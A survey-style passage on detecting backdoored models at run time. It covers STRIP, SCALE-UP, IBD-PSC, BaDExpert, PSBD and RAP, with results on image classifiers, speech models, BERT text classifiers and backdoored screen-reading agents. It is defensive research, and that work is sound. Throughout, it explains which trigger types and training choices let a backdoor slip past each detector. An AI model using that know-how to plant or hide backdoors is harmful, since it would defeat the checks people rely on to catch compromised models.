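In *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack*, Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) tested STRIP while developing an attack meant to evade it. As a baseline, they used three ordinary attacks, in which every poisoned sample gets the target label. BadNets put a checkerboard in one corner of the image, SIG added a faint wave pattern, and WaNet slightly warped the image. Each attack poisoned 4% of the training set. The researchers set STRIP's threshold so that it flagged 1% of clean test images, then measured how many triggered images it missed.

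| Dataset | BadNets | SIG | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 100% | 97.0% |
| GTSRB | 0.2% | 82.5% | 68.0% |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 0% | 19.5% | 27.75% |

On CIFAR-10, STRIP flagged 2.9% of the images with a checkerboard trigger and 1% of clean images, so it was barely better than flagging images at random. The backdoor succeeded on 99.92% of triggered images, and the model's average probability for the target class was close to 100%. STRIP evidently needs more than the model's near-certainty about a triggered input to detect it.

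The result also surprised Peng and colleagues, who had expected STRIP to catch the ordinary attacks and miss their new one. They plotted the scores and found triggered images had a much lower average than clean ones. But quite a few clean images also had very low scores, so a threshold that rejected only 1% of clean images had to be very low, and most triggered images scored above it.

Suppose that clean images average 0.8 bits of entropy, but 3% of them score below 0.001, and that all triggered images score between 0.001 and 0.01. A threshold that rejects only 1% of clean images has to be below 0.001, where it catches no triggered images. Raising it to 0.01 would catch them all, but would also reject at least 3% of clean images. A large difference between the averages therefore doesn't guarantee good detection, because the threshold depends on the few per cent of clean images with the lowest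 entropy.

Fitting a normal curve wouldn't solve the problem. If the clean scores in this example had a standard deviation of 0.5, the boundary would be 0.8 − 2.33 × 0.5, or about −0.37, and STRIP would flag nothing. A defender can at least predict this failure without any triggered inputs by plotting the clean scores before deployment and checking how many are near zero.

On CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues used PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer ResNet variant with 93.57% clean accuracy, while Gao and colleagues used a much smaller network with about 87%. A larger network that fits its data more tightly may stay confident even on blended pictures, consistent with the overconfidence Guo and colleagues measured. But size can't be the whole explanation, because STRIP missed only 0.2% of BadNets images when Peng and colleagues used the same design on GTSRB. Gao and colleagues also found that detection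 improved when they replaced a two-layer CIFAR-10 network with an eight-layer one.

The difference in training is another possible cause. Peng and colleagues applied random crops and mirroring on CIFAR-10 but not on GTSRB. Cropping can cut off a corner patch, and it also changes how the model treats ordinary images. They didn't run the CIFAR-10 test without cropping, so its effect is unknown.

### Patch triggers in later evaluations

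Two papers from 2025 that propose rival detectors also tested STRIP against BadNets, and their results on CIFAR-10 conflict. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *NCCR* (2025) reports a detection score on which higher is also better. The table compares these results with the two earlier ones for patch triggers.

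| Evaluation | Network used on CIFAR-10 | Measure | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | eight convolutional layers | false acceptance rate | 0% | 0% |
| Peng and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | false acceptance rate | 97.1% | 0.2% |
| Le and colleagues | ResNet-18 | AUROC | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| *NCCR* | ResNet-34 | detection score | 0.988 | 0.980 |

STRIP worked well on traffic signs in all four evaluations, but its results on CIFAR-10 ranged from perfect to nearly useless. The good result in *NCCR* came from the deepest of the four networks, which is further evidence that network size alone doesn't explain the poor results.

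The AUROC of 0.64 also suggests a worse problem than a badly placed threshold, because AUROC doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. In that model, a clean image often looked more suspicious than a triggered one. Peng and colleagues found much lower average scores for triggered images, so the two failures may have different causes.

The strength of the blend may explain some of the disagreement. If the second picture is too faint, clean predictions hardly change, and if it is too strong, it can hide the trigger. *TimeGuard* (2026) adapts STRIP to time-series forecasting models and tunes this strength over the values 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0.

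### Where the assumptions fail

STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any input. Le and colleagues tested it against TaCT and SSDT, two attacks whose triggers work only on images from chosen classes. STRIP's AUROC was between 0.43 and 0.51 on both datasets, no better than guessing. Gao and colleagues had already excluded such triggers from their threat model.

STRIP can also detect triggers that differ from image to image. Against IAD, an attack that generates a different pattern for each input, it had an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and almost 1 on GTSRB. Detection depends on the pattern still determining the prediction when another image is mixed in.

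Subtle changes to the whole image often fail this second requirement. For WaNet, Le and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.46 on both datasets, and the high miss rates in the tests by Peng and colleagues are consistent with that result. A warp moves existing pixels slightly and adds no pattern, so an unwarped second picture can easily disrupt it. *NCCR* reports STRIP scores of 0.63 to 0.74 for three other whole-image attacks, which use a blended picture, a wave pattern and a fake reflection. But covering the whole image doesn't necessarily defeat the test. Gao and colleagues detected their transparent cartoon, and Le and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.92 for a blended trigger on GTSRB.

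The third assumption is that predictions stay saturated after blending. An attacker can break this assumption by giving only some poisoned samples the target label, as in the attack Peng and colleagues designed, or by training the model to be unsure about blended triggered images.

STRIP also needs the model to be unsure about blends of clean images, which an imbalanced training set can prevent. *RPP* (2026) studies detection when some classes have many more training examples than others. In the first of its test settings, STRIP's detection score was 98.5 with balanced data, 63.4 at an imbalance ratio of 10 and 18.6 at a ratio of 200. This may be because a model trained mostly on a few common classes predicts them for many blends, whether or not a trigger is present. Rival detectors also got worse, though less steeply. The score for IBD-PSC, which changes the model's internal scaling instead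 of the image, fell from 99.4 to 51.7.

### Sound and screen-reading agents

STRIP can also be applied to sound by mixing one recording into another. *STEP* (2026) tested it against seven attacks on a speech model and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false rejections and false acceptances are equally common. The rate was below 1% for three attacks and between 14.5% and 30.2% for the other four. The first three included an attack that adds a tone and one that adds a natural sound, both of which work on any recording and dominate the prediction. SCALE-UP, a newer detector that changes pixel brightness and was designed for images, performed at chance level against all seven.

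In *IDEA*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) adapted STRIP to agents that read a screenshot, follow an instruction and choose where to click. They backdoored a vision-language model (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) in five ways. They used 1,000 clean steps to set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The table shows how many of 1,000 triggered steps STRIP detected for each backdoor.

| Trigger and the action it causes | Caught by STRIP |
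|---|---|
| Icon in the corner; the agent clicks a fixed point | 93.7% |
| Same icon; the agent types the attacker's text | 0% |
| Icon in a random place; the agent clicks the icon | 16.9% |
| Pop-up banner; the agent clicks the banner | 3.1% |
| Faint pattern over the whole screen | 5.8% |

The first two rows use the same icon, so the trigger's appearance can't explain the difference. Failed attacks can't explain it either, since the attack still succeeded on 858 of the 1,000 steps in the second row. An agent builds an action from a sequence of outputs instead of picking from a short list of classes, so its entropy may depend on the kind of action as well as on how strongly the trigger controls that action.

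In a separate test, Kou and colleagues flagged steps using only the entropy of the unperturbed output, which caught at most 2.5% of triggered steps for each of the five backdoors. The perturbation therefore probably accounted for most of STRIP's ability to detect steps triggered by the corner icon.

### STRIP among current detectors

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found STRIP among the three most popular baselines. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments on a selection of defences, but left out STRIP. They generally preferred newer methods within each category, and chose SCALE-UP to represent detectors that check inputs at run time.

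In their review, Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, as STRIP was, and that performance on small datasets often didn't carry over to ImageNet. Only about 5% of the papers reported running time, as Gao and colleagues did.

In the comparison by Le and colleagues, STRIP's AUROC averaged 0.69 over nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on GTSRB. IBD-PSC averaged 0.89 and 0.84, and their own method averaged 0.97 and 0.96. SCALE-UP, which is newer than STRIP, did better than it on CIFAR-10 (0.77) but worse on GTSRB (0.60).

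The 2025 and 2026 evaluations of STRIP all come from papers proposing other methods, whose developers have less reason to tune a baseline carefully, so the results may exaggerate STRIP's weaknesses. This is less likely to explain the 2022 failure on CIFAR-10, because Peng and colleagues would have had a stronger case for their new attack if STRIP had caught the ordinary one. STRIP is therefore an easy check to run for conspicuous triggers that work on any input, but its published error rates don't transfer from one model to another. A defender relying on STRIP should plant a test backdoor in a similar model and measure how many triggered inputs STRIP misses.

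## Scaling pixels and switching on dropout

A trigger that outweighs the rest of an image should survive disturbances other than blending. Researchers have tested whether a model keeps its original prediction when they brighten the image, amplify the signals inside the network or switch some of those signals off.

### Counting the labels that survive brightening

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, designed a detector for someone who queries a model over the internet and sees only the predicted label. (They are a different team from the one behind the calibration study by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues.) The detector multiplies every pixel by several factors and counts how often the label stays the same. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the detector cuts any result above 1 back to 1. The *scaled prediction consistency* (SPC) is

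$$\text{SPC}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S} \mathbb{1}\big[C(n \cdot \mathbf{x}) = C(\mathbf{x})\big],$$

where $C$ gives the predicted label, $S$ is the set of factors, and the bracket counts 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. An invented case with the factors 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 shows how it works.

| Image | Original | ×3 | ×5 | ×7 | ×9 | ×11 | SPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
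| Clean ship | ship | ship | plane | plane | bird | bird | 0.2 |
| Same ship with trigger | horse | horse | horse | horse | horse | plane | 0.8 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the second image and accepts the first.

Five factors allow only six possible scores, so the defender has few thresholds to choose from. If 15% of clean images score 1, the detector must flag at least 15% of clean images or flag nothing.

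Guo and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and with ISSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image. In a clean model, brightening an image lowered the average confidence in the original label whether or not the image carried a trigger. In the backdoored models, confidence fell on clean images but stayed fairly stable on triggered ones.

### A theorem for half-poisoned data

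Guo and colleagues also offer a theorem, which replaces the network with kernel regression. In this simpler model, every training example votes for its own label, and its vote counts for more the closer it lies to the input. The score for the target class $t$ is

$$\phi_t(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i = t} K(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}_i) + \sum_j K(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}'_j)}{\sum_i K(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}_i) + \sum_j K(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}'_j)}, \qquad K(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{z}) = e^{-2\gamma \|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{z}\|^2},$$

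where the $\mathbf{x}_i$ are clean examples, the $\mathbf{x}'_j$ are poisoned ones and γ is a positive constant. The theorem states that as the number of poisoned examples approaches the number of clean ones, the model assigns a triggered input to $t$ however much the defender brightens it.

The proof pairs each clean example with its poisoned copy. The two differ only where the trigger sits, so the comparison comes down to those pixels. Take one of them, with the value $v$ in the trigger and $x$ in the clean example. After multiplication by $n$, the input has the value $nv$ there. Its squared distance to the clean pixel, minus its squared distance to the poisoned one, is

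$$(nv - x)^2 - (nv - v)^2 = \delta^2 + 2(n-1)\,\delta v, \qquad \delta = v - x.$$

If the sum over the trigger's pixels is positive, the poisoned copy is closer and gets the larger vote. The proof assumes the second term averages to about zero, which leaves $\delta^2$.

That assumption can fail. A grey trigger pixel of 0.5 becomes 1.5 when tripled, which is closer to a white clean pixel (1) than to the original trigger pixel, and the expression equals −0.75. With a white trigger, δ is never negative, so this problem does not arise.

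The required poisoning rate is a bigger limitation. Guo and colleagues poisoned 5–10% of the data in their experiments, whereas the theorem requires a rate close to 50%. At 10%, a poisoned example would need on average more than nine times the vote of a clean one to guarantee the target class a majority. The proof also omits the step that caps pixel values at 1. And it covers only triggered inputs, so it can't explain why the predicted labels of clean images change, which the detector relies on just as much.

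### Detection with and without clean data

SCALE-UP can run without any clean images. If the defender has some from each class, a second version adjusts for classes whose clean images keep their labels unusually often. It uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the clean scores in the predicted class. The published formula subtracts μ/σ from the raw score (SPC), while ordinary standardization would give (SPC − μ)/σ. For a score of 0.8 in a class with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the two formulas give −2.2 and 1. Guo and colleagues say they balance the two terms automatically, which may explain the difference.

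They tested six attacks with success rates of at least 98% and gave the second version 100 clean images per class. The table shows AUROC.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no clean data | CIFAR-10, clean data | Tiny ImageNet, no clean data | Tiny ImageNet, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.947 |
| Label-consistent | 0.947 | 0.954 | 0.904 | 0.911 |
| PhysicalBA (patch varies in place and look) | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
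| TUAP (optimized pattern over the whole image) | 0.816 | 0.830 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.946 |
| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
| Average | 0.928 | 0.933 | 0.905 | 0.909 |

The clean images made little difference here but helped more on a different network, VGG-19, where they raised the average on Tiny ImageNet from 0.868 to 0.887.

The choice of disturbance mattered far more. When Guo and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise instead of brightening the images, the average on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.724, and detection of WaNet and ISSBA was no better than chance. Unlike STRIP, SCALE-UP also detected triggers that work only on images from one class, with an AUROC of 0.971 on CIFAR-10.

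Later tests of SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10 agree on BadNets but not on subtler triggers. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) and *BaDExpert* used SCALE-UP as a baseline for their detectors.

| Attack | Guo and colleagues, no clean data | Hou and colleagues | *BaDExpert* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| Blend | not tested | 0.644 | 0.809 |
| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.672 | 0.663 |
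| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.942 | 0.716 |

Differences in training may be responsible. Guo and colleagues trained most of their models without augmentation, and a network that has never seen altered images may change its predictions more readily when a clean image gets brighter.

### When brightening erases the trigger

Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, looked at individual images that SPC gets wrong. Brightening can wash out the trigger or make it blend into the background. In a CIFAR-10 image with a Blend trigger, the pattern had practically vanished once the pixel values were multiplied by 7, and the backdoor stopped working.

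Dark clean images cause the opposite error. Two neighbouring pixels of 0.05 and 0.15 become 0.25 and 0.75 when multiplied by 5, so the outline between them gets sharper. Brighter pixels of 0.3 and 0.6 are both capped at 1, so the outline disappears. A dark object can therefore keep its shape and its predicted label even when the scaling factor is high.

To address this, the method brightens only the part of the image that matters to the backdoor. It subtracts a small constant from the pixels, so that the trigger reaches white at a higher scaling factor, and multiplies the image by a learned mask. It then averages a score over the scaling factors, with +1 for each factor at which the label stays the same and −1 for each at which it changes. An image whose label stays the same at eight of eleven factors gets (8 − 3)/11 = 0.45.

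The defender doesn't know the mask in advance, so the method learns it while dividing the training set into suspected and unsuspected images. It looks for a mask that keeps predictions stable on the suspected images, and for a division that leaves images with negative scores unsuspected. This makes zero the cut-off, so the defender doesn't have to set a threshold by hand. The method also needs no extra clean data. Pal and colleagues report that it improves average AUROC by about 4% to 36% over existing methods.

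### Amplifying the network instead

Because pixel values have a maximum and a network's weights don't, Hou and colleagues' detector, IBD-PSC, amplifies the network instead of the image. It alters the *batch normalization* layers, which standardize the signals inside the network, then multiply them by a learned factor and add a learned offset. IBD-PSC multiplies both learned values by 1.5, starting at the end of the network and adding one earlier layer at a time until the altered model misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean images. From that point it builds five altered models, each with one more amplified layer than the one before.

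The score is these five models' average confidence in the label that the original model predicted. If their confidences for a clean image are 0.70, 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the score is 0.35. If their confidences for a triggered image are 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95, the score is 0.976, which is above the threshold of 0.9.

With 100 clean images, IBD-PSC had an AUROC of at least 0.97 against all seven attacks in the main CIFAR-10 test, including 0.998 for Blend and 0.984 for WaNet. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, its lowest AUROC was 0.967. IBD-PSC did much better than SCALE-UP on the attacks that brightening detects poorly, but it did less well in the later comparison by Le and colleagues.

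Hou and colleagues also prove that, if the internal features follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions, amplifying a single layer enough makes the model assign any input to the target class. This would explain why clean images lose their labels while triggered ones keep theirs. The theorem also implies that clean images from the target class should keep their labels and so look like triggered ones. But the altered models often moved these images to other classes that are harder to learn, a result Hou and colleagues call unexpected. The theorem evidently doesn't describe the moderate amplification that the detector uses.

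*BaDExpert* fine-tunes two copies of the suspect model. The first is trained at a low learning rate on about 2,000 clean images with deliberately wrong labels, and soon loses its ability to classify clean images but still responds to the trigger. Fine-tuning the second copy on correct labels weakens the backdoor somewhat while the copy still classifies clean images well. The ratio of the two copies' confidences gave an average AUROC of 99.0% over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.5% for SCALE-UP. The method also detected nearly all triggered images on ImageNet, including those given to a vision transformer. With only 200 clean images, AUROC against Blend on CIFAR-10 fell to about 90%.

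Other researchers have applied the same idea beyond classifiers. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) amplifies and weakens the attention signals in image generators, and *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) changes the background behind objects.

### Dropout uncertainty and its exceptions

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's internal signals. Developers normally use it only during training, to reduce overfitting. *Monte Carlo dropout* keeps it on at prediction time, runs the same input several times and uses the standard deviation of the top class's confidence to measure uncertainty. Confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 give a standard deviation of 0.16, while 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99 give about 0.005.

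If models learn triggers more easily than ordinary features, this uncertainty should be lower for poisoned samples than for clean ones. *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this before building a detector on it, measuring the uncertainty throughout 100 epochs of training an 18-layer ResNet on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Under most attacks, it was clearly lower for poisoned samples, and the gap stabilized in the later epochs.

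WaNet and Adaptive-Blend, which faintly overlays a cartoon on the image, were exceptions. Under WaNet, predictions on poisoned samples were sometimes as uncertain as those on clean samples, or more so. Under Adaptive-Blend, predictions on poisoned samples were slightly more uncertain than those on clean training images. The poisoning rate was 1% for Adaptive-Blend and 10% for the other attacks.

A low poisoning rate gives the model fewer poisoned samples to learn from, but it can't explain the WaNet result. Both attacks also use *cover samples*, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Adaptive-Blend had one for every poisoned sample and WaNet had two. If the models couldn't distinguish cover samples from poisoned ones, the best-fitting confidence in the target class would be 50% for Adaptive-Blend and 33% for WaNet, by the earlier calculation for mixed labels. The models distinguished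 them to some extent, since the attacks still succeeded on 87.1% and 95.5% of triggered test images, but the conflicting labels may well have lowered the models' confidence.

Li and colleagues then tripled the pixel values before applying dropout, hoping to disrupt clean features more than triggers. This raised the model's uncertainty on clean images under most attacks, but under WaNet it narrowed the gap between clean and poisoned images. Under the label-consistent attack and Adaptive-Blend, uncertainty was only slightly lower for poisoned images than for clean ones. Li and colleagues also had no good way to choose the dropout rate without knowing the attack.

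### Measuring how far confidence falls

Another weakness of standard deviation is that it measures how much the dropout runs differ from each other, but not how far they are from the original prediction. Suppose a model gives a clean photograph 0.98 for "cat", and three runs with dropout give it 0.97, 0.96 and 0.98 for "plane". The runs are similar, so the measured uncertainty is low, even though the prediction has changed from "cat" to "plane".

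Li and colleagues found this kind of shift in the predicted labels themselves. They trained networks without dropout, then switched it on after each residual block and ran every image three times. At a suitable dropout rate, about 80% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models' predictions on clean images changed, almost always to the target class, while predictions on poisoned samples hardly changed.

They attribute this to "neuron bias". In their account, training leaves some pathways in the network predisposed towards one class, and the trigger strengthens the pathways towards the target. Dropout removes many of the details that identify a cat or a ship, so the network predicts the class it is predisposed towards. As evidence, they compared the last layer's responses to a clean image and its triggered copy. The responses differed without dropout and became almost identical with it.

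The comparison fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since two images that now get the same prediction would probably produce similar responses in the last layer anyway. A clean model can also have a default class. In one, about 60% of the clean training images that changed label changed to a single class. On Tiny ImageNet, the backdoored models mostly favoured a class other than the target. The detector still works in that case because it needs clean predictions to change, but not to any particular class.

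Some clean images keep their label under dropout but lose much of their confidence, so Li and colleagues based their score on confidence. *Prediction shift uncertainty* (PSU) is

$$\text{PSU}(\mathbf{x}) = P_c(\mathbf{x}) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P_c^{(i)}(\mathbf{x}),$$

where $c$ is the class predicted without dropout, $P_c$ is the confidence in it, and $P_c^{(i)}$ is the confidence in the same class on the $i$th run with dropout. The paper's abstract describes PSU as a variance, but the formula is a drop in confidence. If a clean image starts at 0.98 and falls to 0.10, 0.25 and 0.05, its PSU is 0.85. A poisoned sample that starts at 0.999 and gets 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98 has a PSU of 0.02.

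The resulting method, PSBD, screens a training set. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and sets aside some clean images, which don't need labels and number 5% of the training set's size. PSBD chooses a dropout rate at which about 80% of the model's predictions on the clean images change, and the percentage that change across the whole training set is as far below that as possible. It then flags every training image whose PSU is below the 25th percentile of the clean images' PSU values.

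The second condition gives only a weak signal when poison is rare. If poisoned samples never change label and 80% of clean predictions do, the overall rate of change is 72% at a poisoning rate of 10%, but 79.2% at 1%. The latter is only 0.8 points below the clean rate, which is about the size of the chance error in a clean set of 2,500 images. PSBD nevertheless found 98.2% of the Adaptive-Blend samples on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of poisoned samples it flagged, then the share of clean samples it flagged. The poisoning rate was 10%, except for Adaptive-Blend, where it was 1% on the first two datasets and 2% on Tiny ImageNet.

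| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% / 10.4% | 98.7% / 20.2% | 98.9% / 8.8% |
| Blend | 100% / 13.5% | 91.0% / 20.7% | 91.9% / 10.8% |
| TrojanNN | 98.3% / 17.1% | 95.2% / 21.2% | 96.1% / 22.2% |
| Label-consistent | 99.2% / 13.0% | 94.4% / 20.3% | 83.9% / 3.9% |
| WaNet | 100% / 11.6% | 99.6% / 11.5% | 95.9% / 8.6% |
| ISSBA | 100% / 11.3% | 99.9% / 21.1% | 88.6% / 20.9% |
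| Adaptive-Blend | 98.2% / 18.4% | 89.9% / 19.4% | 94.9% / 9.5% |
| Average | 99.4% / 13.6% | 95.5% / 19.2% | 92.9% / 12.1% |

SCALE-UP averaged 89.9% and 24.4% on CIFAR-10, 45.4% and 33.8% on GTSRB, and 72.2% and 25.1% on Tiny ImageNet, using the same training sets. When Li and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate from 10% to 5%, PSBD's average detection rate stayed above 93% on all three datasets.

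PSBD still discards a lot of clean data. At the average rates for CIFAR-10, a defender with 45,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned images would throw away about 6,100 clean ones and miss 30 poisoned ones. With Blend on Tiny ImageNet, about 800 of 10,000 poisoned samples would remain, which may be enough to plant the backdoor again.

### What each probe needs

The weakest access suits SCALE-UP, and the methods with better published results ask for more.

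| Probe | Output it uses | Access to weights | Clean images | Model runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | labels | no | none, or about 100 per class | 1 + 5 brightened copies |
| IBD-PSC | probabilities | yes | 100 | 1 + 5 altered models |
| *BaDExpert* | probabilities | yes | about 2,000 | 1 + 2 fine-tuned copies |
| PSBD | probabilities | yes, after training a model | 5% of the training set, unlabeled | 1 + $k$ with dropout |

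Hou and colleagues tested a version of IBD-PSC that counts matching labels, as SCALE-UP does, to measure what the probabilities contribute. Under BadNets, the label-counting version wrongly flagged 9.76% of clean images outside the target class, compared with 1.88% for the version that averages confidence.

Guo and colleagues found that SCALE-UP took only about 5% longer than an ordinary prediction when they submitted all the copies as one batch. The model still has to process every copy, and a user who pays per query would pay for six. On three attacked vision transformers, *DetectViT* (2026) measured 25 to 70 milliseconds per image for SCALE-UP, and up to 4.29 seconds for a detector that applies blurring and other distortions.

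### Clean images that stay stable

A prediction that survives one of these disturbances must rest on features that survive it. An attacker may have planted those features, but ordinary images can contain them too. *BaDExpert* also tested "natural" triggers, patterns that a clean model had learned from ordinary data and that changed its predictions 99.2% of the time. The detector separated images with these patterns from other images with an AUROC of 92.3%, so an alarm doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

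Clean images from the target class are especially easy to mistake for triggered ones, because they keep their label if a disturbance pushes most predictions towards that class. The table shows the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that each detector wrongly flagged in Hou and colleagues' tests.

| Attack | SCALE-UP, target class | SCALE-UP, other classes | IBD-PSC, target class | IBD-PSC, other classes |
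|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.74% | 29.00% | 0.20% | 1.88% |
| Blend | 54.28% | 19.80% | 18.34% | 2.64% |
| WaNet | 76.70% | 28.11% | 69.20% | 8.16% |
| ISSBA | 93.93% | 20.70% | 17.22% | 0.61% |

Hou and colleagues conclude that IBD-PSC works whether or not a clean image belongs to the target class, but the WaNet row contradicts this. If the ten classes are equally common, those two rates mean the detector rejects about 14% of all clean images.

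PSBD may have the same problem on CIFAR-10, where dropout pushes clean predictions towards the target class. At a 10% poisoning rate, clean images already in that class make up 10–11% of the clean training data. PSBD wrongly flagged a similar share of clean images under BadNets, 10.4%, which hints that the false alarms are mostly images from the target class, but only a breakdown by class could confirm this.

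Brightening can also make clean images look backdoored. An image with only pure black and pure white pixels doesn't change when SCALE-UP multiplies its pixel values, because black stays at zero and white is already at the limit, so it always gets the maximum score. Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP can fail on MNIST and GTSRB, and suspect that models overfit the clean images in such simple datasets. For MNIST, whose digits are mostly black and white, the limit on pixel values may be enough to explain the failure.

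These errors occur even in models without a backdoor. In the *BaDExpert* tests, SCALE-UP reduced the accuracy of an unattacked CIFAR-10 model from 94.1% to 77.0% when each rejected clean image was counted as an error. *BaDExpert*'s own detector reduced it to 93.1%.

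## Confidence tests for triggered text

A detector can blend two photographs by averaging their pixel values, but words can't be averaged, so a detector for text has to delete, replace or add whole words. Replacing many words may remove the trigger, so a triggered text looks like a clean one. It can also turn the text into nonsense. Replacing only a few may leave the meaning intact, so a clean text keeps its confident prediction, as a triggered one would.

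### Replacing most of the words

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) adapts STRIP to text. The image version, by an overlapping team, blends other pictures into a model's input and measures how uncertain the model becomes. The text version makes 100 copies of the incoming text and replaces 70% of the words in each, at random positions. The new words are the most distinctive ones in another text from a clean held-out set, as ranked by TF-IDF, which is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in the rest of the collection. In both versions, the score is the average prediction entropy over the copies.

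When a task has only two classes, the detector takes the new words only from texts of the class the model did not predict. If it filled a positive film review with words from another positive review, the model might still be confident that the review is positive, even without a trigger.

Gao and colleagues tested this on IMDB film reviews and on consumer complaints sorted into ten classes. The trigger was seven words at fixed positions in a 100-word review and ten in a 150-word complaint. The attacks succeeded on at least 99.5% of triggered texts. The table shows the false acceptance rate at two false rejection rates. An LSTM reads a text word by word, and a 1D CNN scans it for short patterns.

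| Data and model | 3% of clean texts rejected | 1% of clean texts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, LSTM, words from both classes | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| IMDB, LSTM, words from the opposite class | 2.05% | 7.10% |
| Complaints, LSTM | 3.50% | 19.6% |
| Complaints, 1D CNN | 0.15% | 6.10% |

These rates are worse than those of the original image tests, where STRIP missed at most 1.85% of triggered inputs while rejecting 1% of clean ones. The paper's abstract gives an average false acceptance rate of 1.1% for text at the 3% setting. That figure averages 2.05% and 0.15% but leaves out the LSTM for complaints. Including it raises the average to 1.9%.

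The long triggers probably helped the detector. If it replaces 70 of 100 words at random, at least one of seven trigger words survives in more than 92% of copies, while a single trigger word would survive in only 30%. If copies with the trigger have an entropy near 0 and all others average 0.8 bits, a one-word trigger gives an average of about 0.56 bits, which may be well within the range for clean reviews.

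The method is also expensive, because the model has to classify 100 copies as well as the original text.

### Training one word to lower confidence

In *RAP* (robustness-aware perturbation), Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) added a single word to the text instead of replacing any. They had found that a trigger works almost regardless of the text around it. In BERT models they had backdoored for Amazon reviews, the trigger word "cf" produced the target class at least 99.5% of the time even when every other word was random. One extra word therefore shouldn't much affect a trigger that can override 200 random ones.

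Adding an ordinary word wouldn't change the model's confidence on a clean text much either, so the defender picks a rare word and adjusts its *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, so that adding it does. All the model's other parameters stay fixed, so its predictions on texts without the word don't change. Yang and colleagues took this idea from a backdoor attack that alters only the trigger word's embedding.

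The defender also chooses a class to protect, such as "not spam" in an email filter, because an attacker would probably want triggered inputs to receive it. Let $p(x)$ be the model's probability for the protected class on text $x$, and $p(x + \hat{t})$ the same probability after the defender puts the special word $\hat{t}$ in front of the text. Training minimizes

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big\{\lambda\big[c_{\text{low}} - p(x) + p(x+\hat{t})\big]^+ + \big[p(x) - p(x+\hat{t}) - c_{\text{up}}\big]^+\Big\},$$

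where $[z]^+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, λ is normally 1, and the average covers clean validation texts from the protected class. The loss is zero when the word lowers the probability by an amount between $c_{\text{low}}$ and $c_{\text{up}}$, which Yang and colleagues set to 0.1 and 0.3. The upper bound keeps the word weak enough not to disturb triggered texts as well.

Take three clean positive reviews, with invented probabilities, at some point during training.

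| Review | Probability of "positive" | With the added word | Drop | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

The average loss is 0.06. Training now tries to make the word stronger on A and weaker on C.

After training, the defender measures the drop on each clean validation text and sets the threshold at a low percentile. To reject 1% of 1,000 clean texts, the defender sorts the drops and takes roughly the tenth smallest, say 0.06. If the threshold is negative, Yang and colleagues increase λ and train again. At run time, RAP checks only texts that the model assigns to the protected class, and flags those with a drop below the threshold. A clean review that falls from 0.96 to 0.80 (a drop of 0.16) passes, but RAP flags a triggered review that falls from 0.999 to 0.996 (a drop of 0.003). Both reviews are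 still classified as "positive" after the change, so a detector that uses only labels couldn't tell them apart.

Saturation may explain part of the difference. Suppose the added word lowers the logit margin by 2 on every text. With two classes, confidence on a clean review with a margin of 3 falls from 95.3% to 73.1%, a drop of 22 percentage points. Confidence on a triggered review with a margin of 10 falls from 99.995% to 99.97%, a drop of about 0.03 points. RAP would separate these two reviews even though the word had the same effect on both margins. It would also flag a clean review with a margin of 10, so it needs a word that has a larger effect on very confident clean texts.

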